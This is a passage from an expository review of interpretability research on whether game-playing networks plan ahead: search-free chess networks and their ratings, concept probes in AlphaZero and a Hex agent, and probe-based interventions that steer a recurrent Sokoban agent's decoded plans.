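If the agent paces because its plan isn't ready, a plan decoded at the start of a cycle should match the agent's later moves less well than one decoded at the same time step in a level where the agent doesn't pace. The plan should also improve faster during the cycle than it does over the same number of ordinary steps. Researchers need to compare the same time steps because a plan is likely to improve during the first few steps of any level, which is also when most cycles happen.

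If the agent were looping out of indecision, a probe would find complete routes from the start, with the network switching between them, instead of a partial route that grows. If the loops were mostly accidents, plans should be no worse at the start of a cycle than at other times and should improve no faster during it. If the agent were only checking for traps, a probe might predict some later moves from the layout of the board, but its predictions should be no better after the loop than before.

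## Strong play without search, and concept probing in AlphaZero

Strong play led researchers to suspect that chess networks were planning. People and chess programs choose moves partly by working out what could follow, so a network that plays well in a single pass, without a search program, might be doing some of that work internally.

### Ratings with and without search

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should on average score

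$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Ratings come from games within one pool of players, so the same number can stand for different strengths in different pools.

By May 2024, a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only Leela's policy network had reached ratings above 2600 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in rapid, which is somewhat slower. Jenner and colleagues, who cite the bot, rank it clearly below the best human players and far above most amateurs.

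Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) reported a higher number in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which first appeared as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that relies on search, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To play, the network runs once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

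This network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level in that pool, but only 2299 against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. Humans resign lost games, whereas bots play them out; ratings in the two pools may not be on the same scale; and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks master strength. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings for equally strong players, and that nobody has tested these networks in long classical games.

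The 2895 rating also involved a little search. The network often rated several winning moves as equally good and switched between ways of winning without finishing the game. So when it predicted a winning chance above 99% for all of its top five moves, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. Stockfish helped only in positions that were already won, but this probably turned some draws into wins.

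Ruoss and colleagues ran their own tournament, with 400 games for each pair of players, which gives a cleaner comparison because every player is in the same pool. They also tested the players on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move in the solution was right.

| Player | Search outside the network | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
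| AlphaZero, value output | one move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full system | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy output | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value output | one move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full system | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |

Playing by the value output means trying each legal move and evaluating the resulting position, which is a search one move deep. AlphaZero's puzzle score was 56% with the policy output and 82% with this search. If the policy output already reflected a thorough internal look-ahead, the search should have helped less. But the two outputs learn different targets, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of missing look-ahead.

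A full search adds much more, so whatever these networks do in a single pass doesn't replace it. With 400 simulations, Leela gained 566 points over its policy output, enough to score about 96% against the policy output alone. The system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rose from 1,658 with its policy output alone to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

Search-free networks have improved since 2024. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a 191-million-weight Leela transformer in a tournament, with the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network fixed at 2299. The transformer reached 2374 with its policy output, which takes one pass per move, and 2466 with its value output. Miłosz and colleagues call Leela's released Chessformer the strongest search-free network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports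 that the policy output of this released network, BT4, won all five games against a human rated above 2100. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, but these come from a separate pool of chess engines and can't be compared directly with the tournament ratings.

### Why strength is weaker evidence than a thinking-time gain

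The DRC learned Sokoban from reward alone, whereas the chess networks learned from the output of search. If $\pi(a)$ is the share of visits that the search gave to move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, training reduces

$$-\sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a).$$

The search looks ahead before it produces $\pi$. Suppose it follows a knight fork to the capture of a queen and therefore gives the fork most of its visits. From many such labels, the network could learn the shape-based fork heuristic, and it would then play as if it had calculated the capture. Good moves are therefore evidence of lookahead, but that lookahead may have happened in the search that trained the network.

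Ruoss and colleagues argue that their network learned an approximation of Stockfish's algorithm, because it does well on positions it has never seen. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their puzzle set also appear in the training data. As with the unseen Sokoban levels, this is strong evidence against memorization, but it doesn't show whether the network uses heuristics or look-ahead, because a network can approximate an algorithm's output without carrying out its steps. Ruoss and colleagues write that their policy "cannot explicitly plan ahead" and depends on good value estimates, while Jenner and colleagues consider it possible that the same network searches internally.

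The training labels explain the network's aimless play in won positions at least as well as a lack of planning does. Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, whether it took three moves or ten, so training never favored the shorter one. The network also has no memory of its earlier moves, so two good plans made on successive turns can conflict.

These networks are also limited because they are feedforward and keep no memory from one pass to the next. Researchers can't give them extra thinking steps, and the networks can't gain time by pacing back and forth.

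The nearest substitute is to compare networks with different numbers of layers, because each layer allows one more step of computation. Ruoss and colleagues did this while holding the number of weights roughly constant:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

We would expect the jump between four and eight layers if the deeper networks followed lines of play further. But deeper networks can also build more complicated heuristics, and neither possibility explains why four layers did worse than two. Each row is a separately trained network, so differences in how well training went can hide an effect of depth or be mistaken for one. The thinking-time test avoids this problem by comparing a network with itself.

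A rating also averages over all the positions in a game, many of which may need little calculation. Miłosz and colleagues found that a network's puzzle skill can improve without a matching gain in game strength. They trained Leela's released network further through self-play without search, learning from the results. After about 2,000 updates, it solved 94.9% of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of checkmates in four, up from 77%. Its strength in games stayed the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points, so it would score about 18% against the original network.

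Look-ahead should matter most in puzzles, since each has a single winning move whose benefit often appears only several moves later. If a network can get better at puzzles while getting much worse at chess, its rating must depend heavily on something else, such as judgment in quiet positions. A network could therefore have a high rating with very little look-ahead. Puzzle scores are better evidence of look-ahead, but a network could also score well by learning many tactical patterns.

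### How concept probes work

Before Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves in Leela, other researchers trained probes to find familiar game concepts in AlphaZero. The probes used the network's activations, so the results aren't behavioral evidence, but the work could have revealed look-ahead if there was any.

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. Some concepts are yes-or-no, such as whether the player to move has both bishops, and others are scores, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took many from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves for features such as forks, pins and pawn structure.

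AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations. For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at every layer and at many points in training. For concepts with a numerical score, the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $z_n$ is the layer's activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the true value of the concept. The last term penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. Training used up to 100,000 positions from human games, and testing used another 30,000. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board and on the network before it had learned anything.

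Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, probed an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. The simplest of the nine concepts they studied is the bridge:

```
 . X .
. A B .
 . X .
```

The two X pieces don't touch, but both touch the empty cells A and B. If the opponent plays at one of these cells, X connects the pieces by playing at the other.

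Lovering and colleagues trained each probe on boards with and without a concept. As a control, they trained a second probe after rearranging the cells of every board in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the shapes. The first probe's advantage over the second measures how much the network's processing contributes to representing the concept.

They paired the probes with behavioral tests of whether the agent can use a concept when a game depends on it. For the bridge, they built 100 positions in which the opponent attacks a bridge and the agent loses unless it answers in the right cell.

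### What the probes found, and when it appeared

McGrath and colleagues could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. By the tenth layer, a probe explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish 8's overall score. Other probes detected whether the player to move was in check or could capture the opponent's queen. Concepts involving pawns were often hard to read, possibly because the board has many pawns and the penalty on the probes' weights favors concepts that depend on few activations.

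For most concepts, probe accuracy rose over about the first ten layers and then leveled off. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers choose the move or compute features they didn't probe for. For some concepts, including Stockfish's overall measure of threats, accuracy peaked early and then fell. The network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe can't detect.

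Most of these concepts became readable around step 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value output from a few broad concepts. The balance of pieces began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety and mobility became important from about 32,000.

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a coauthor, reached a similar timeline from games alone. He studied sample games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The version from 16,000 training steps lost to the one from 32,000 mainly because it misjudged the value of pieces, and the next version's advantage over the 32,000-step one was mostly in king safety. So behavior predicted something about the network's evaluations, at least to an expert who knew what to look for. But these are differences in knowledge, and a version that judges king safety better doesn't necessarily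 look further ahead.

In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that the full agent, with search, began to pass the behavioral tests before the policy network could pass them without search. The full agent also improved on the tests before the probes improved. The comparison with the policy network is more direct because it uses the same tests for both, while the comparison with the probes is rough because it compares a 5% rise in one measure with a 5% rise in another.

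The imitation argument predicts this order. Early in training, the search finds the right reply to an attack on a bridge by trying out moves. The network then trains on the search's choices until it gives the same reply in one pass. By the end, the network may just recognize the shape. A bridge is a pattern on the current board that shows how to answer the opponent's next move, so a player who knows the pattern doesn't need to work out the attack or the reply.

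Lovering and colleagues also found that the middle layers best encoded what they call long-term concepts, while the final layers best encoded short-term ones. A bridge is short-term if it is already connected to the player's edges, so that using it wins the game, and long-term otherwise. The probe tests for the same shape in both cases, and the network can encode either kind of bridge without representing a sequence of moves. The paper's abstract relates these concepts to long-term and short-term planning, which makes the result sound closer to look-ahead than it is.

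### Signs of look-ahead in the probing studies

Jenner and colleagues say that the chess studies by McGrath's and Schut's teams did not specifically analyze the potential for search or look-ahead. That is a fair description of the experiments, but McGrath and colleagues did report signs of look-ahead in 2021.

The clearest sign of lookahead came from a probe for whether the opponent could deliver checkmate in one move. Unlike most other probes, it kept getting more accurate in later layers of the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network itself had learned "at least a single-move lookahead" and did not rely entirely on the search for this.

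The probe's errors in predicting Stockfish 8's overall score were another sign. Among the most extreme errors were 12 positions that the probe scored much more favorably for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Many of these positions were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for a pending capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle, so its network has to account for the capture. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers examined for such errors, which makes a lucky find less likely.

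McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without specifying any concepts in advance. One pattern in the third layer seemed to show how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Others showed possible diagonal moves, extending further across the board in later layers.

These findings show that the network computes which moves are possible for both sides. Any network that looks ahead would need this information, but so would one that relies on heuristics about attacked pieces and exposed kings. A threat of checkmate is a property of the current position, so the network could detect it without representing the position after the move, by checking whether an enemy piece can reach a square next to the king and whether the king has any escape. The probe also doesn't show that the threat affects the network's choice of move. McGrath and colleagues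 considered testing this by changing the activations but worried that doing so could push the network into states it never reaches in normal play.

So the result is consistent with one-move look-ahead, but it isn't evidence of a plan, because none of these probes tried to predict a move the network will make. A network might encode twenty possible captures without encoding which one will happen.

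In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) observed that the earlier work on AlphaZero had not considered search or sequences of moves. They looked for concepts that motivate a plan, which they defined as a deliberate sequence of actions. They wanted to discover chess ideas that humans don't yet have and teach them to strong players.

They started from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues ran the network on the positions along each line and looked for a direction $v$ in its activations that separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They chose the $v$ with the smallest total size of weights such that

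$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the preferred and rejected lines. If $v$ stands for active pieces, for example, the pieces are at least as active throughout the line that AlphaZero prefers. For concepts that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI agent improve at similar positions and it seemed absent from human games. They gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters more often found its moves in new puzzles on the same concepts. In one position, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the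 other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

The improvement is evidence that the directions capture something useful, though comparing four players before and after is a small test. It isn't evidence that the network plans, because the search program produced the sequence of moves and the network processed each position in it separately. A direction that represents active pieces could distinguish the two lines even if the network, given the starting position, represented none of the moves that follow.

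The researchers already had what they needed for a direct test. They could have trained a probe to predict a later move in AlphaZero's preferred line from the activations at the starting position, then changed those activations to see whether the first move changed too.

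## Plans decoded from the Sokoban network and altered by intervention

Bush and colleagues ran this kind of test, a probe followed by an intervention, on a DRC(3,3) agent that plays Sokoban. The agent was trained for 250 million steps, an eighth as many as the agent in the pacing experiments, and solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels.

### Two labels for every square

Before Bush and colleagues could look for a plan, they had to guess what form it would take. They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends on the squares next to it, and the DRC's memory has a place for every square. They defined two labels based on this guess.

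The *agent approach direction* of a square is the direction the agent will be moving when it next enters that square. The *box push direction* is the direction the agent will next push a box off the square. Each label is up, down, left, right or never, where "never" means the agent won't do this in the rest of the episode.

Here is a small level with one box, and the labels for an agent that solves it by moving right, right, down, right, up and up. A dash means "never".

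```
Level      Agent approach   Box push
######     ######           ######
#   .#     #----#           #----#
#    #     #---U#           #---U#
#@$  #     #-RRU#           #-RRU#
#    #     #--DR#           #----#
######     ######           ######
```

The agent pushes the box right twice, walks around below it and pushes it up twice. To push a box off a square, the agent has to step onto that square in the same direction, so the two maps agree on the four squares that the box leaves. The maps differ in the bottom row because the agent walks there without pushing anything.

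The labels cover only the future. After the first step, the agent is standing where the box was and won't enter that square again, so the square's label changes from "right" to "never" in both maps. A different agent that pushed the box up first would produce different maps of the same level, so researchers can only fill in the labels after the episode is over.

The agent's map contains a sequence of actions. To read it, one starts at the agent's square and repeatedly moves to the neighboring square whose label matches the step needed to reach it. In this level, only one neighbor matches each time, and following them recovers all six moves. On a busier board, routes cross and the agent returns to the same squares, so the map may not determine the order of the moves.

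### Reading the labels from the network's memory

The smaller probes used only the 32 memory values at one square, taken after the last of the three ticks, and had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers. The larger probes used a 3 by 3 patch of squares and had 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 3,000 episodes, about 107,000 positions, and tested them on 1,000 episodes with new levels. They also trained baseline probes of both sizes on the raw board.

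Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1. For each label, let $P$ be the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are right, and $R$ the share of squares with that label that it finds. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels. A probe that always answers "never" scores zero on the four directions, so its macro F1 is below 0.2. Averaging the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each label gives these results:

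| Probe input | Agent approach, one square | Agent approach, 3 by 3 | Box push, one square | Box push, 3 by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The one-square probe on layer 2 was right 91% of the time when it predicted an upward push, and it detected 92% of the squares where an upward push was coming.

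The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its only input is what is on the square, such as a wall or a box. It never predicted up, down or left. The 3 by 3 baseline is a better comparison, but its input still excludes targets on the other side of the board. The gap between the baselines and the other probes therefore shows that the network brings information from elsewhere on the board to each square, in a form that a linear probe can read. That information may not be a plan. If boxes usually go to the nearest target, a probe could also predict many pushes from a network that only computed the direction of that target.

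Bush and colleagues also tried probes that read patches of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 squares. The larger patches added little, so the network seems to store each label at the matching place in its memory. They then tried simpler labels that recorded only whether the agent would enter a square, or push a box off it. These were only slightly easier to predict than the full labels, whereas the directions should have been much harder to read if the network stored only which squares it would use. Finally, they reversed the labels, using the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. One-square probes did moderately worse on the first and slightly worse on the second. This makes sense, since pushing a box off a square and stepping onto that square are the same event.

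A probe can score well on single squares and still get the whole plan wrong. If it gets each arrow right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten arrows of a route right only about 35% of the time. When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often with a mistake such as a missing arrow. Their most detailed examples come from moments when at least one layer contained a complete solution, so these examples don't show how often the network forms one.

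The maps of box pushes had far fewer mistakes than the maps of the agent's own movement, where most errors involved walking between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect the agent mainly plans routes for boxes and fills in its own steps as needed.

### A plan stored as a list of moves

The network could instead have stored its plan as a list, with one slot for each upcoming action. Bush and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Since such a list needn't be tied to any square, they gave each probe a layer's entire memory. Each therefore needed 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a one-square probe.

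The probes did only slightly better than matching ones on the raw board. Bush and colleagues think even this small advantage came from the square labels, which contain some information about the next few moves. A linear probe can't simply follow the arrows, because it would have to find the agent and work out which of several paths comes first.

They concluded that they had falsified the idea that the agent plans with a list of actions. That is a little too strong, because a linear probe would miss a list that the network stored in a more complicated form. But the result shows that probing for the square labels wasn't guaranteed to succeed, since probing the same network for a different form of plan failed.

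### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these labels, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They then tried to make it take the long route by changing its memory.

In *Agent-Shortcut* levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either of two paths. A simplified level, with one box instead of four, looks like this:

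```
Level          Changes to the memory
##########     ##########
#        #     #xxxxx   #
#@####.$ #     #@####.$ #
# ####   #     #D####   #
#        #     #        #
##########     ##########
```

The player has to reach the right side of the box and push left. Going over the top takes ten moves, including the push, and going around the bottom takes twelve. The researchers use the addition described earlier, $g' = g + w_k$, to add the probe's weights for "never" to the memory at each square marked `x` and the weights for "down" to the memory at `D`.

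They repeated the "never" part at every step, and the directional part until the agent stepped onto that square. In *Box-Shortcut* levels, the agent can push a box to a target along a short or a long route. Here they likewise put the "never" weights on the short route and the directional weights on the box's starting square.

Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size. The table gives average success rates over five trained and five random probes.

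| Layer changed | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random control did surprisingly well in Agent-Shortcut levels. Its results varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so at least one of the five random probes must have diverted the agent in more than half the levels. Evidently, disturbing the memory along the short path can be enough to keep the agent off it. The Box-Shortcut result at layer 3 is more convincing because random weights almost never worked there.

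Another worry is that the network may treat the "never" weights like a wall. The agent would then take the long path because the short one seemed blocked, whether or not it had represented a plan. Bush and colleagues therefore tried the directional part of the intervention alone. It succeeded less often, with a much larger drop in Agent-Shortcut levels than in Box-Shortcut ones. They suggest that the agent plans its own walking mainly by avoiding certain squares, but relies more on directions when planning where to push boxes.

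Multiplying the weights by too small a number had little effect, while multiplying them by too large a number lowered the success rate, probably by pushing the memory into states that never occur in normal play. Adding arrows to the second and third squares of the long route helped when the weights were small but hurt when they were large.

In the published examples, the researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the network completed the rest of the plan. Four steps later, the probes decoded a plan that followed that route.

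### Making the agent leave a corridor open

Another experiment, which doesn't use the "never" weights, tests whether the network's representation of a later move can change its current one. Bush and colleagues made 200 *Cutoff* levels, similar to the corridor levels described earlier, in which pushing the near box onto its target blocks the way to the far one. The agent solved most of these levels when given extra thinking time, but none without it.

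In one version of the experiment, the researchers took the weights for the agent walking into the corridor and added them to the memory at the entrance square. This made the network represent that the agent would later step onto that square, but didn't specify what to do with the box. At layer 2, the change was highly successful. The agent pushed the near box out of the way instead of onto the target, and solved levels it otherwise failed.

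In another version, Bush and colleagues changed only the box's label, so that the network represented pushing the near box out of the way. At layer 2, this worked no better than random weights, but at layer 3 it worked much better than changing the agent's label. They infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, and still adjusts its box routes at layer 3.

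The first version is the closest of these experiments to a direct test of look-ahead, because changing a step that would come after the push changed the push itself. In ordinary play, the added weights also predict that the agent will enter a square and from which side, which suggests they mean more than "keep this square clear". Predicting where the agent will walk and keeping boxes out of its way is much of what a plan does.

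### Predictions and interventions on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues did similar work at about the same time on their own DRC(3,3). Their probes used 192 numbers for each square, taken from all three layers. They trained and tested the probes on hard Boxoban levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

Their box probe predicted the direction in which a box would next move from each square. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. By comparison, the median solution to an unfiltered training level is 30 steps long. The 90% figure seems to count only moves that took place, so it doesn't penalize the probe for predicting moves that never happened. The probe's F1 score, which does penalize this, was 86.4 out of 100.

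If a probe can predict a move 50 steps ahead from the network's activations, the network represents more than its next few moves. This is weaker evidence that the network uses that information to choose its moves, because a box in a narrow passage may have only one way out, which makes its direction predictable from the layout alone. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe predicted a different direction, and checked whether the agent's action changed to match.

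Their method of changing the activations was more precise. Adding a probe's weights, as Bush and colleagues did, raises the score for a direction by the same amount every time, however high it was before. Taufeeque and colleagues chose a target score $\alpha$ and made the smallest change that reached it. With activations $h$ and probe weights $p$, the new activations are

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

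If the score is already above $\alpha$, nothing changes. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They needed this method to see an effect on hard levels. For each probe, they tried several values of $\alpha$ and kept the best.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Causal effect, average | Causal effect, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
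| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average column gives the share of all attempted changes that worked. Many of these attempts were meant to produce a bad move, such as pushing a box against a wall when the agent would later need to get it off. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the box changes seemed to work only when they didn't lead to a simple deadlock. The best-case column therefore considers the three directions other than the box's original one, and counts a success if at least one of them works without causing a simple deadlock.

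The best-case score should be higher than the average because it gives each position three chances. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would succeed in $1 - 0.507^3 \approx 87\%$ of positions, slightly more than the observed 82.5%. For the agent probe, the same calculation gives about 20%, close to the observed 20.7%. The increase from 49% to 82% therefore doesn't show that the network was rejecting bad moves. The average better indicates how often a given change works, and it is still a large effect for the box probe.

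The effects could also be short-lived. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues imposed a roundabout route for a box, and the agent followed it for the four steps the intervention lasted. On the fifth step, it switched to a shorter route. When they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed and followed a better one.

Interventions had a more lasting effect when two routes were equally good. In one level from the pacing experiments, the agent sets off to the right, comes back and then goes left. Changing its represented direction on the first step could make it commit to either path. This fits the idea that the agent was undecided, since a small change toward one plan was enough to stop the pacing.

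### Why the two papers' success rates differ

Bush and colleagues had more success changing the agent's route than changing a box's route, while Taufeeque and colleagues found the reverse. The success rates measure different things:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handmade, with a workable second route | Hard Boxoban levels |
| Where they changed the memory | All of the short route and the first square of the long one | The square where the box or agent is |
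| What counts as success | Solving the whole level by the long route | A matching change in the agent's action |

Getting the agent to solve a whole level by the longer route may have been easier than changing one action, because the handmade levels always offered a good alternative and the researchers kept pushing the agent toward it. On a hard level, the requested move may be a blunder, and the rest of the memory still contains the original plan.

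The agent probes also differ in what they predict. Bush and colleagues predicted the direction from which the agent would enter a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues predicted the direction in which it would leave. Bush and colleagues had found the leaving direction harder to decode, but it suits Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a plan, because someone who knows where the agent will be can look up what it will do there.

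The reversal probably has more to do with when the agent's own direction matters. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent is choosing where to walk before it pushes anything. On ordinary levels, it spends much of its time pushing boxes, and the box plan may then decide where it goes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues give this explanation for a low score on agent movement in a later experiment that changed individual memory channels without probes. That score was still 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe, so the probe itself was probably part of the problem.

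Bush and colleagues scored their probes on ordinary Boxoban levels and used handmade levels only for the interventions. Taufeeque and colleagues call their tests more rigorous because they used standard levels. That is fair for the interventions, but they also write, incorrectly, that Bush and colleagues evaluated the probes on toy levels.

### Whether the network compares plans

Together, the two projects provide strong evidence that the DRC represents a plan and acts on it. They used separately trained networks, different probes and different levels, and in both, changing the represented future changed what the agent did. This meets Taufeeque and colleagues' definition of a causally represented plan. It also meets the first and third of Bush and colleagues' conditions, that the agent forms plans and that those plans influence it.

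It also rules out the pattern-checker as a full account of the DRC. That imagined network never represents a later move, so it would have no route to decode and no later step to insert. Some of the DRC's moves may still come from heuristics, since about half of the attempts to change box directions on hard levels failed.

The interventions don't show that the network meets the remaining condition, evaluating plans by predicting their consequences. In the Shortcut levels, the agent normally takes the shorter route, but it could do this without estimating how good either route is. It could extend both routes one square at a time and follow whichever reached its goal first. Adding "never" to one route and an arrow to the other would redirect a network that worked this way just as well.

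The Cutoff levels come closer to showing that the network compares plans, because the network changed a push that conflicted with a later step. Detecting a conflict is a simple form of evaluation, but the network could do it by repairing a single plan, without ranking several. To show a comparison, researchers would need to find two candidate routes in the network at the same time, change the representation of one route's value, and see the agent switch to the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found neither simultaneous plans nor a value for each plan. Bush and colleagues' main evidence for evaluation comes from observing how the decoded routes change from one tick to the next.

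## How the decoded plan changes during thinking time, pacing and training

A probe can decode the plan from the network's memory after any tick, so researchers can track the plan while the agent stands still or walks in circles. If thinking steps help because the network is still forming its plan, the plan should improve during those steps. If the agent paces for the same reason, it should pace when its plan is poor. Either prediction could have failed even though the network represents a plan and acts on it. For instance, the network might have completed its plan in the first three ticks, and the extra time might have helped in some other way.

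### The plan during thinking steps

If the network refines its plan during thinking steps, the decoded arrows should match the agent's later moves better with each tick. Bush and colleagues tested this by holding their agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. After each tick, they used one-square probes to decode where the agent would walk and push boxes, and scored these predictions against what the agent did in the rest of the episode. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both kinds of prediction in all three layers.

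Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar rise with the box probe for their own DRC(3,3). They also measured the length of the decoded plan in two ways, and both measures grew over the thinking steps. The first counts every square from which the probe predicts a push. The second starts at each box, follows the predicted pushes from square to square, and adds up the lengths of these chains. Scattered predictions increase the first measure but not the second, so the second is a better sign of a usable route.

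The F1 score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the agent slowly settled on a blunder and then carried it out. The plan probably does become more likely to solve the level, though, because the same kind of delay also lets the agent solve more levels.

Part of the rise could come from the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of each episode out of their probe's training data, so the probe may read the network's memory less accurately early in a level, whatever plan the memory contains. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on whole episodes, so this is less of a problem for their result.

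Taufeeque and colleagues also examined two networks that should use extra time less well. DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick per move, formed a better plan when given thinking steps, but the plan predicted distant box moves less well than DRC(3,3)'s did. The levels DRC(3,3) first solved after more thinking steps had longer solutions, but this wasn't true of DRC(1,1), so the smaller network apparently can't use extra time to solve longer levels.

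A box probe that read all the ResNet's layers together reached an F1 score of 84.5 out of 100 on medium levels, close to the DRC's 86.4 on hard ones. The ResNet has no memory, and as expected, its decoded plan was no better at later steps than at the first. Within a single pass, probes on separate layers became more accurate from the early to the middle layers. The ResNet seems to build a plan layer by layer and then start again at the next move. The thinking-time test can't detect such a plan, because showing this network the same picture again only repeats the same computation.

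### Routes that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded box routes at successive ticks or steps in handmade levels to see which parts of a plan change, since F1 scores don't show this. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, until the two parts met. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

The network also dropped routes that couldn't work. In one level, the arrows after the first tick showed a box taking the shortest route to the central target, down through a corridor. But the box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have reached the side it had to push from next. It would also have cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced the short one.

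In another level, the arrows during the first three ticks led two boxes to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. Over the next two ticks, the lower box's route changed to a different target.

These revisions are the main evidence for Bush and colleagues' second condition, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences. In both levels, the network replaced a route whose problem would have appeared only after several pushes. But Bush and colleagues chose five examples to illustrate each pattern, so the examples don't show how often the network corrects a bad route or abandons a good one. A fairly simple mechanism could also produce the second revision. If two routes that end at the same target weaken each other, one will disappear without the network estimating the value of either.

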